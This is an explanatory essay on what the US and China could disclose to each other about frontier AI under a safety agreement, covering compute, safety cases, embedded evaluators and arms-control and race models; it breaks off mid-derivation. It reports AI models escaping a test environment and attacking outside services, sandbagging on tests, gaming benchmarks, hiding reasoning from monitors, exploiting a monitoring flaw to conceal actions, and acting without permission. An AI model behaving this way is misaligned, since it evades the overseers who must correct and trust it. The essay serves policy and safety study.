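# Sharing information about frontier AI between rival states

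## What could rival states tell each other about frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few companies do this work, nearly all of them in the United States or China. The two governments are rivals, but each has reason to worry about accidents and misuse in the other's laboratories as well as its own, and researchers have proposed agreements that would hold both to common limits. Any such agreement would require each side to share some information about its systems with the other. But much of the information an outsider needs to judge whether a system is safe would also help that outsider build one.

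### What goes into a frontier system

Developers build frontier AI by combining compute, data and algorithms. Compute, or computing power, comes from specialised chips that run by the tens of thousands in data centers. Because chips differ in power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the power of a single H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

Developers use data in two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of text, mostly from the open internet, and American and Chinese developers use largely the same text. In post-training, developers use more specialised material to teach the model to reason, write software or carry out long tasks. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would use 55% by late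 2026.

Algorithms are the methods used to develop a model: the architecture (the layout of the network), the training recipe, and the way of scoring the model's attempts at a task. Training turns all of this into model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

A better algorithm gives the same capability for less compute, so analysts often fold the two into one quantity:

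effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the algorithms

If a laboratory with 10,000 H100-equivalents learns a method that needs only a third of the compute for the same result, it can do what would have taken 30,000 with the old method, without buying more chips.

Chips still matter, though. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from one of the leading American developers, argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute but don't replace it, since finding them takes many experiments and experiments take chips. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that would prefer an international agreement to a race, comes to much the same view. It modelled a case in which AI systems multiplied the number of first-rate researchers by a thousand, but progress became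 only 25 times faster because the researchers had to wait for compute to test their ideas.

Chips are very hard to copy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all the computing power behind notable models comes from one chip foundry in Taiwan. That foundry, TSMC, depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has managed to make. A rival who stole the full design of a chip would still lack the machines, the factory and the years of practice in running it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. High-bandwidth memory is one of the bottlenecks. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about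 11% of Nvidia's.

An algorithmic insight, a piece of know-how that a developer may want to keep secret, may fit on a few pages or in one researcher's memory. The person who shares it still has it, and nobody can take it back from the recipient. The AI Futures Project thinks this is why the big companies in both countries stay within about a year of each other, because methods spread through published papers, hired staff and theft. Weights are information too, but they make a large file, and a data center with a slow enough outside connection can make copying them over the network impractical. A slow connection does little to protect an insight that someone can explain in an afternoon.

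### Seven kinds of information, from least to most revealing

A government that wanted to inform a rival would have a good deal to choose from. There is no agreed scale, but a rough order, by how far each item would help the rival build a system of its own, runs like this:

1. Notice of an incident, such as a warning that an AI agent has broken out of its test environment. The rival learns that this kind of failure happens and roughly what the system could do, but not how anyone built it.
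2. Evaluation results, the scores a model gets on tests of, say, hacking or biology. The rival learns how capable the system is, and so how far ahead or behind its own developers are.
3. Evaluation methods, meaning the test questions, the grading tools and the tricks for drawing out a model's best performance. The rival learns what the other side can measure, and gains both a yardstick for its own training and a chance to prepare its models for the test.
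4. Safety techniques, for instance ways of making a model refuse dangerous requests or of watching its reasoning for signs of deceit. The rival learns to make its own systems more dependable, which can also make them more useful.
5. Compute inventories, the number of chips and where they are. The rival learns the size of the whole effort and the largest training run it could support, and also gets a list of addresses.
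6. Training code and architectures. The rival learns how to reach the same capability with less compute, and can apply the lesson to every later model.
7. Model weights. The rival gets the finished system, which it can run, strip of its safeguards and train further without having paid for the original training.

This ranking is approximate, especially at the bottom. Weights give the recipient one model immediately, while training code takes longer to be useful and requires chips to run it on. A state that is a few months behind and has plenty of compute might well prefer the code.

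The value of a disclosure also depends on what the rival already knows. Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* points out, though according to Anthropic the leading ones are starting to keep their best work private. The US government can therefore test many Chinese systems without China's help. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the result (CAISI, 2026). It has since published a preliminary comparison of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, with American ones, in which it had to estimate Kimi's hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with wide error bars.

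Outsiders can also estimate the computing power of a large data center. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company statements and information about the chips. A national total is much harder to estimate. Epoch's estimate of the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025 ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total compute. The gap between the low and high figures equals about sixteen sites the size of Horinger. An honest inventory from China would give Washington a great deal of information that it hasn't been able to get from satellites.

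### Why the United States and China are the main case

No third country is close to either the United States or China. Epoch estimated in October 2026, using customs data, that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. All other countries together have the remaining 18%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure for China. It finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Google alone held about a quarter, some 5 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding the median estimate for smuggling raises it to around 8%, so the two figures for China conflict less than they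 seem to.

Comparing laboratories is more informative about frontier development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top US developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese developers, including rented capacity.

The gap in models is much narrower. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, shows that every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. By late November 2026, the leading public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's composite index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,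 which reports these scores, says the lag could grow to nine months as Washington cuts off access to rented chips and American companies make their models harder to imitate. All these estimates are based on public releases. ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while.

Other accounts have the two countries nearly level. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. A small percentage gap can coexist with a lag of many months. In Epoch's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 154.0, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released two weeks later, scores 144.6, a gap of 6%. But OpenAI's o4-mini had already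 scored 144.9 in April, seven and a half months before DeepSeek's release. The zero point of such an index is arbitrary, so percentages on it mean little, and the lag in months is a better guide to how long a secret stays valuable.

IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months rather than seven. It attributes the difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. If that is right, Chinese developers already gain a good deal from American work without any agreement. The two sides would also bring different things to an exchange. American laboratories can run many more experiments and probably hold more unpublished methods, though outsiders can't count them, while China's shortage of chips gives its developers a strong reason to want methods that save compute. The two governments, which now have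 an official dialogue on AI, would have to get most of this information from their own companies before sharing it.

### What an agreement would involve

Proposals for a joint regime rely on four terms, and Plan A, one of the fuller proposals, includes an example of each. Plan A is a scenario in which the AI Futures Project describes what it thinks would be the best course of events, beginning with a US-Chinese agreement in the late 2020s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarises it. The summary is sympathetic, since the blogger who wrote it also wrote some of the plan's text.

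A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. In Plan A, the safety case for AI systems about as capable as the most gifted people rests mainly on confinement. The systems run in guarded data centers whose outside connections are so slow that copying the weights out over the network would take decades. Human monitors and other AI systems watch what they do.

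Green-lighting is a joint decision to allow a training run, a system or a deployment. In Plan A, the two countries set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together at the same rate. Each time they raise it, developers in both countries may build up to the new level.

A covert project is AI development that a state or company hides from the other parties to an agreement that bans or limits it. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. As a worst case, it assumes that a government has hidden the rest and is using them to train a dangerous military system. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The 98.5% figure looks optimistic given Epoch's wide range for the number of smuggled chips, although even smuggled chips, in large numbers, need large buildings and a lot of electricity, which makes them harder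 to hide.

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. Under Plan A, auditors from each country would work in the chip factories and in the other's licensed data centers, where equipment would monitor what the chips are doing. Engineers would need another year or two to get that equipment ready.

Suppose the agreement is in force and both countries have accepted a cap on capabilities. An American company seeks approval for a new model. Its test scores are below the cap, but the company trained it with a new method that needs a third of the usual compute. The Chinese auditors aren't satisfied with the scores and ask to see the method. They worry that the model may have deliberately underperformed on the tests, or that the method may have produced a system that no longer writes out its reasoning in words a monitor can follow.

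Washington has to consider who else would see the new method. If China has about two million H100-equivalents, as Epoch's smuggling estimate implies, a hidden 1.5% would be 30,000, a little over a third of the Horinger site. With the new method, those chips could do the work of 90,000. Licensed developers in both countries would save money by using the method, but the cap would stop them from using it to build a stronger model. A hidden laboratory would ignore the cap, so it would benefit most from the disclosure. The method could reach that laboratory even if none of the auditors were spies, because they would have to understand the method to check it and would take that knowledge home.

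The same reasoning applies with the countries reversed, and each government knows the other has worked through it. If Washington refuses, Beijing can't tell whether the Americans are guarding a trade secret, hiding a flaw in the model or protecting a secret laboratory of their own. It can either accept the model on trust or withhold approval, and withhold it again every time an American company finds a better way to train.

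## Why does judging an AI system safe require so much disclosure?

The Chinese auditors in that example had good test scores and still asked for the training method. Governments sometimes accept less information. In the summer of 2026 the US government approved the public launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after CAISI tested it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*, OpenAI also sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions during the review. Nobody had published a standard for the model to meet. While the release was still on hold, a former White House staffer complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that even the administration didn't know what a company would have to show.

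Washington can be informal with American companies because it has power over them. A few weeks earlier it had forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. Beijing would have no such power over an American company, so it would have to settle its doubts before approving anything.

### Why test scores are not enough

Until recently, outside testers often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, a lab that tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists several risks that such testing misses. Companies use their own models long before the public can, and a model with bad aims could do harm inside the company, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Testing finished products also could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models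 broke out of a test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Much of the risk also depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to alarms. A model may also detect that someone is testing it and behave better than it otherwise would.

A regulator would want to know at least the system's architecture, the training process, whether people can read the model's reasoning, the test results, and the failures the developer already knows about.

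### A safety case, step by step

Safety cases predate frontier AI, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces them to safety-critical industries. In a safety case, the developer makes a broad safety claim, divides it into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. The regulator then looks for a claim that does not hold. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a similar method for outside assessors, who would try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

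In November 2026 Apollo announced a trial of the method, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will check:

- Training gave the model no incentive for subversion.
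- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- The model has not attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Suppose the American company in the earlier example makes the same four claims about its new model.

To check the claim about training, the auditors have to see how the company rewarded the model. In reinforcement learning, a common method of post-training, the developer sets tasks, scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. If the scoring program has a loophole, the model can learn to exploit it, and a general description of the method won't reveal the loophole. The auditors need the tasks, the scoring code and a record of any corrections the company made. They also need checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to find out when a bad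 behaviour first appeared.

Test results support the claim that nothing will make a model act subversively only if the company didn't train the model to do well on that kind of test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks for good behaviour. The scores look the same either way, so auditors would need to see both the tests and the training data to compare them.

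To check the claim about internal use, the auditors need records of known failures, including what the monitoring system flagged, and a list of the uses it didn't cover. They also need to know about failures in earlier models. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to build later models from the same base, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. An auditor who saw only one of those later models might not know to look for the old faults.

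To check a claim that a model's reasoning is detectable, auditors need to know its architecture and how it was trained. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which makes it easier to monitor than a model that leaves this out. A developer can lose this advantage by switching to an architecture in which the model reasons in numbers that people can't read, which researchers call neuralese. Auditors can spot this from the architecture. A developer can also lose the advantage by rewarding the model for a chain of thought that looks good, because the model may learn to leave the bad parts out. Auditors need the training records to find out what the developer rewarded.

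If monitors can't read an AI system's reasoning, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence that the system is safe, because attempts to misbehave may have gone unnoticed. Whether they can read it depends partly on the architecture, so auditors can't easily leave the architecture out and rely on the other evidence.

Companies guard this information closely, even from evaluators they have invited. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, broad access to its systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that model architecture would remain off limits to them. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports only that Anthropic may redact some architecture details from what METR publishes. If NDTV's account is right, METR can't check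 directly whether a model's written reasoning is all of its reasoning, and has to judge from the model's behaviour or take it on trust.

### Approving a training run

All four claims are about a model that already exists, but when a developer asks for permission to start a training run, there is no model to test yet.

OpenAI ran into this problem after the Hugging Face attack. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale to gather evidence that the large run would be safe. In September OpenAI set out how a developer could make a safety case for training a new model. thezvi thought this would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, but wasn't sure it would be enough. By November OpenAI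 had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. The company concedes that the new requirements slow its releases.

OpenAI thus accepts that a developer should have to justify a training run as well as a release. But its own staff make these judgements, which an internal advisory group may review and a committee of its foundation's board oversees. The staff can ask the researchers directly how the small run differs from the large one.

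A foreign regulator deciding whether to approve a large training run would need evidence it could check. Evidence from a small run applies to a large one only if both use much the same method, so the regulator would have to compare the training recipes. It would also want results from runs of several sizes, to see whether bad behaviour grows with scale. Those results would show a rival how much capability the developer gains from each increase in compute. A regulator that approves training runs may therefore need more information than a regulator that approves finished models.

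### What METR could and could not ask

The best evidence on how much an outsider can learn without such access comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies let METR use their most capable internal models and gave it some unpublished information, such as how they used those models in-house. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge.

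Cotra, who helped run the project at METR, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so METR couldn't follow a standard checklist. By her account, the team had to decide in advance what argument about risk it wanted to make, then write questions to gather the information needed for it. Each question needed an obvious connection to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. METR could ask whether a company's models used an architecture that let them think in neuralese, and all four companies said theirs did not. But it couldn't ask open-ended questions, such as how the training process worked in detail, which might have revealed dangers nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to a security audit in which the auditor can't see the building plans and has to ask whether anyone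 knows of an unlocked door.

METR's contacts at the companies passed its questionnaire to more senior staff. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and METR received an official response. The companies could redact anything they had shared. For several months, only a small group inside METR could see and discuss all the material. After the redactions were finished, the group could talk to more of its peers, who raised many considerations it had not thought of.

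METR also tried embedded red-teaming, in which an outsider works inside a company and attacks its safeguards. In the first exercise, one METR employee did this for three weeks and couldn't tell even his manager how it was going.

A questionnaire can settle little between rivals. Four American companies told METR, an American evaluator, that they didn't use neuralese architectures, and they had some reason to be truthful, since their staff might contradict them. If a Chinese laboratory gave the US government the same one-line answer, the government would want to see the architecture. Redactions would also be harder to accept. METR accepted that a small group knew more than they could tell their colleagues, but a government is unlikely to approve a rival's system because two of its own inspectors think it is safe without being able to give their reasons.

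METR has worked with both less and more access since then. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Reviewers who have only a document can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence, but they can't check that evidence against the company's systems.

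METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had much more access at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, though OpenAI had someone accompany them and its devices never left the premises. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. A questionnaire would have had little chance of revealing it, because people can't report a flaw they haven't noticed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that didn't indicate what OpenAI had redacted.

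Access doesn't help much if the evaluators lack the time or people to use it. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident.

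In October METR asked developers for roughly the access that an employee studying the same questions would have, including training code. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that outsiders need deep access, but says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, like compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic can handle this with contracts and redactions for its own evaluators, but would find that much harder if the evaluators worked for the Chinese government.

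### Crude caps and fine-grained rules

How much a regulator has to see depends on the rules it enforces, and some rules require very little. One example would be a cap on training compute of one million H100-days, where an H100-day is one H100-equivalent running for one day. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need at least 100 days to reach the cap. An inspector who can count the chips and confirm how long a run lasts can enforce the cap without reading any code, provided the developer isn't secretly using a second site.

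A ban on all large-scale AI research would be simpler still. The AI Futures Project thinks compute declarations and physical inspections could enforce such a ban without either country giving the other digital access to its data centers. The project's Plan A uses much finer-grained rules, but its scenario includes a ban of this kind for about six months in 2029.

A compute cap becomes less restrictive over time as developers find methods that need less compute. Regulators could test new models, notice the improvement and lower the cap without learning the methods. But they would always be reacting to models that already exist.

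The AI Futures Project mainly objects that crude caps waste the extra time they give researchers. One of Plan A's authors argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than what researchers can do during it. The science of keeping AI under control might need hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed, and the author hopes that capable AI systems could do much of it far faster. A cap on capabilities would also limit the systems available to help. Researchers would have to study weaker systems, too, and their findings might not apply to later ones. If the world had paused AI development before the invention of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, much of the safety research done during the pause would probably have been useless afterwards.

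A compute cap can also discourage safer designs. Suppose an architecture with readable reasoning needs twice as much compute to match the capability of a neuralese one. Under a cap of one million H100-days, a developer who picks the readable design ends up with a weaker model. If regulators can see the architecture, they can ban neuralese and let everyone use two million H100-days to reach the same capability. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of extra burden a safety tax, and it wants an agreement that gives developers enough room to bear it.

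Regulators could try to keep the crude cap and exempt safety research from it. But a training run that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably may also make the model more useful, so inspectors would need to see the code and data to decide whether the run qualifies. Without that access, they could either refuse all exemptions or accept the developer's classification of each run.

The same author has put numbers on the choice, as the chance of what the author calls a great future:

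| Regime | Estimated chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of uniform slowdown under harsh compute caps, with no exemption for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

These figures are one person's judgement, and the 45-point gap between the first two rows is not due to disclosure alone. The top row assumes governments carry out the plan well, but one of the author's colleagues sees about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade badly within ten years. Plan A also includes large subsidies for safety research, which governments could also pay under a crude cap. The author thinks even a naive slowdown is probably better than none.

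The AI Futures Project wants nearly all AI research published, a design it calls total research transparency, so that many people have access and not just a few inspectors. If only government officials can see the research, they have to rely on employees of the companies they regulate for technical advice. A sealed team of auditors would be more independent, but the group doubts that one team would have enough expertise and thinks it risky to trust a single body. Wide access would also make loosely worded rules enforceable. Many companies say they don't intend to put "too much training pressure" on a model's chain of thought, and several have admitted to training on it by accident. Nobody can define "too much" precisely yet, but outside experts who can see the training could object when a company goes too far.

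Fine-grained rules require someone to know which practices are dangerous. If Cotra is right about the state of the science, regulators with full access might still disagree about what to ban, at least in the first years. Disclosure would help them learn, but a crude cap could be in force in the meantime.

IFP rejects blunt measures such as a ban on new data centers, which would slow AI research but also prevent useful applications. It prefers an intermediate option: setting thresholds for the particular kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks, and encouraging companies to move people and compute away from that research once they cross one. Someone would still have to measure how much AI is speeding up the research, though this sounds less intrusive than reviewing every training method.

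METR needed months of deep access to Anthropic to estimate how much AI progress had sped up. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, though a regulator would want that information when deciding where to set the threshold.

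## Why would a government hold back from a rival it has agreed to work with?

Anthropic could redact its analysis of the bottlenecks because METR had no power to make the company publish it. A government that has signed an agreement with a rival would risk more by refusing to share information, since the rival might withdraw. But it also has more to lose from openness than a company does, and several of its reasons for holding back are unrelated to cheating.

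### What each side has to lose

The most obvious motive is to stay ahead. In 2026 IFP published 23 policy ideas for dealing with AI systems that do AI research. According to *Import AI 468*, an issue of Clark's newsletter, IFP wants the United States to develop verification technology and keep open the option of cooperating with other countries. It also wants to extend the American lead, which would give the country more time to manage the risks. These aims would conflict if a Chinese auditor asked to see an unpublished training method, because such methods are part of the lead.

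A government may also want to hide a weakness. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) discusses earlier models of arms races in which states that seem weak build up arms in secret so that they can bargain better later. In another of these models, states hide their capabilities for the same reason, even when secrecy makes war more likely. China has a comparable reason to be vague about its chips. An honest inventory would show Washington that its export controls are working if the number of smuggled chips is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range, or that many chips are getting past them if it is near the top. Washington could take either result as a reason to tighten the controls.

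Chinese officials have long argued that equal transparency about nuclear weapons favours the stronger party. A country with a small arsenal relies partly on its rivals not knowing how many warheads it has or where they are. If both sides reveal everything, the country with thousands of warheads gives up much less. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University, expects little openness about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities in the near term. In his chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he attributes this to the sensitivity of the subject, the difficulty of verification and a persistent lack of trust, and suggests that China and the United States start with less sensitive matters.

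The argument about the stronger party applies well to compute. If the top American developers have 16 times as much as the top Chinese ones, as IFP estimates, Beijing already knows it is far behind and would only have that confirmed by a mutual declaration, but Washington would learn how few sites it would have to disable to stop Chinese frontier development. The argument is weaker for methods, because American laboratories probably hold more unpublished ones, so China might gain more from an equal exchange. Even then, a method that tripled the efficiency of everyone's chips would raise the two sides' effective compute from 16 and 1 to 48 and 3, which triples the absolute gap and leaves the ratio the same.

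Much of the information belongs to companies, and Anthropic reportedly won't show all of its own even to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. To share such information, the US government would have to make American companies show their methods to officials of a country where some of their main competitors are based. Chinese companies would object for the same reason, at least to sharing work they no longer publish.

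Disclosure can also help an attacker. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* points out that information gathered for monitoring may reveal other capabilities or targets, which a state can use to gain a military advantage. In AI, the targets would include data centers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) mentions two proposals for keeping the United States and China cooperating through the threat of sabotaging or destroying each other's data centers. One comes from the AI Futures Project, and the other from a group that includes Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. A Chinese official who had read either proposal would hesitate to disclose the locations of China's data centers. American companies also have vulnerabilities to protect, such as the flaw that outside researchers found in OpenAI's monitoring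 system.

A government may also doubt that its rival will do its part. At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined, but thought it would be very hard to enforce one. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from his remark. Some American critics of arms control go further. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the US government is so keen to protect agreements that it is reluctant to call out violations, and keeps complying long after its opponents have stopped. The paper is about arms control in general, but an official who believes it would want to see a great deal of China's AI work and show very little in return.

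Finally, each side may suspect that talk of safety is a way to slow it down. Xiao Qian, a deputy director at the same Tsinghua centre as Sun, supports cooperation on AI safety and says Chinese and American experts share many of the same fears. She also complains that Washington treats China only as a strategic rival, and warns against viewing all AI governance in terms of "technological containment". She doesn't accuse the Americans of using safety as a pretext, but a government that already sees chip restrictions as containment could easily see a proposed cap on capabilities the same way. Many Americans worry instead that a rival will press ahead if their own companies slow down. Others suspect the companies themselves. After several American AI leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the firms already in front.

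These motives call for different remedies. An inspection method that reveals less would help with the fear of attack and the protection of company property, but it would not sway a government that simply wants to win. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that people tend to concentrate on the technical problem of how a state can prove its compliance without helping spies, but that both sides must first be willing, at least in principle, to make a deal.

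### When no level of inspection works

Governments that want to cooperate can still fail to do so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals hardly ever negotiate arms agreements when, in theory, they could reach the same result as an arms race without the expense. They think monitoring is the main obstacle. A state has to be open enough to convince its rival that it is complying, but not so open that it endangers its own security. Because of this transparency-security trade-off, no deal is possible if the least openness that would reassure the rival is more than the state can safely allow.

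Invented numbers make the condition easier to see. Suppose Washington wants to inspect Chinese AI development, and compare everything with a value of 0 for having no agreement. An agreement that both sides keep is worth 10 to China. If China runs a covert project and inspectors miss it, China gets 30. If they catch it, China loses 20. Let *t* be the chance that inspectors catch a covert project, which rises with the amount they see. Cheating is then worth

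30 × (1 − *t*) − 20 × *t* = 30 − 50*t*

China does better by complying if 10 is at least 30 − 50*t*, which means *t* must be at least 0.4. Washington can trust the agreement only if its inspectors would catch a covert project at least 40% of the time.

Inspection also reduces China's security, whether or not it cheats. Suppose the loss is 15*t* if inspectors only count chips. The agreement is then worth 10 − 15*t* to China, which stays above zero until *t* reaches about 0.67, so both governments would accept any level of inspection between 40% and 67%. But if inspectors have to read training code to find a covert project, the loss might be 40*t*. China would then accept no more than 25%, while Washington still needs 40%. No level is acceptable to both, even though China would not want to cheat at 40% and both countries would be better off with an agreement than without one.

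In this example, a deal is possible only if China's loss from complete exposure is 25 or less. Inspectors who could learn the same amount about compliance while seeing fewer secrets would reduce that loss. Washington could also make the agreement more valuable by offering a concession worth another 10, such as access to chips. If China cheated, it would still benefit from the concession until inspectors caught it, so successful cheating would now be worth 40. China would comply if *t* were at least a third and, even with code inspections, would accept any *t* up to a half, so a deal would be possible again.

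In Coe and Vaynman's basic model, only one side can arm. Their online appendix extends the model to let both sides arm, and their main results still hold. An agreement on AI would be two-sided, with each government both inspecting and open to inspection.

AI could make the trade-off harsher than it is for most weapons. An inspector who counts missiles learns where they are, which is useful in a war, but not how to build them. If the agreement collapses, the inspected country can move its missiles, but it can't take back a training method that an inspector has understood.

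Vaynman's later book tries to explain why rivals sometimes accept intrusive verification and sometimes settle for very little. According to New Books Network's summary, *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. An AI agreement might therefore become possible because of political changes that have little to do with AI.

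### A race in which knowledge makes things worse

Coe and Vaynman focus on the harm that openness does to the state that opens up. Openness might also make the technology more dangerous for everyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of a race to develop the first very powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and found that the teams were often safer when they knew less about each other.

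Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team builds a safe AI first, the losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In each of three conditions, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The conditions are easiest to follow with two teams.

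**Nobody knows any capability, including their own.** Both teams choose the same safety level and each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

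*s* × *e* / μ = 1/2, so *s* = μ / 2*e*

with a maximum of 1. If μ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A strong team expects to win, so it takes fewer risks than a weak team. In equilibrium, a team's safety level is its capability divided by 1 + *e*, again capped at 1. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a team with 0.2 chooses 0.1.

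**Everyone knows every capability.** Now the leader's safety depends only on its lead and on enmity. Call the lead Δ and suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*. To overtake it, the second team has to make up the lead by taking fewer precautions, so it must go just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, because that is the chance that its AI will be safe. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI is safe, which is worth (1 − *e*) × *s* on average. The second team has no reason to overtake as long as

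(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ / *e*

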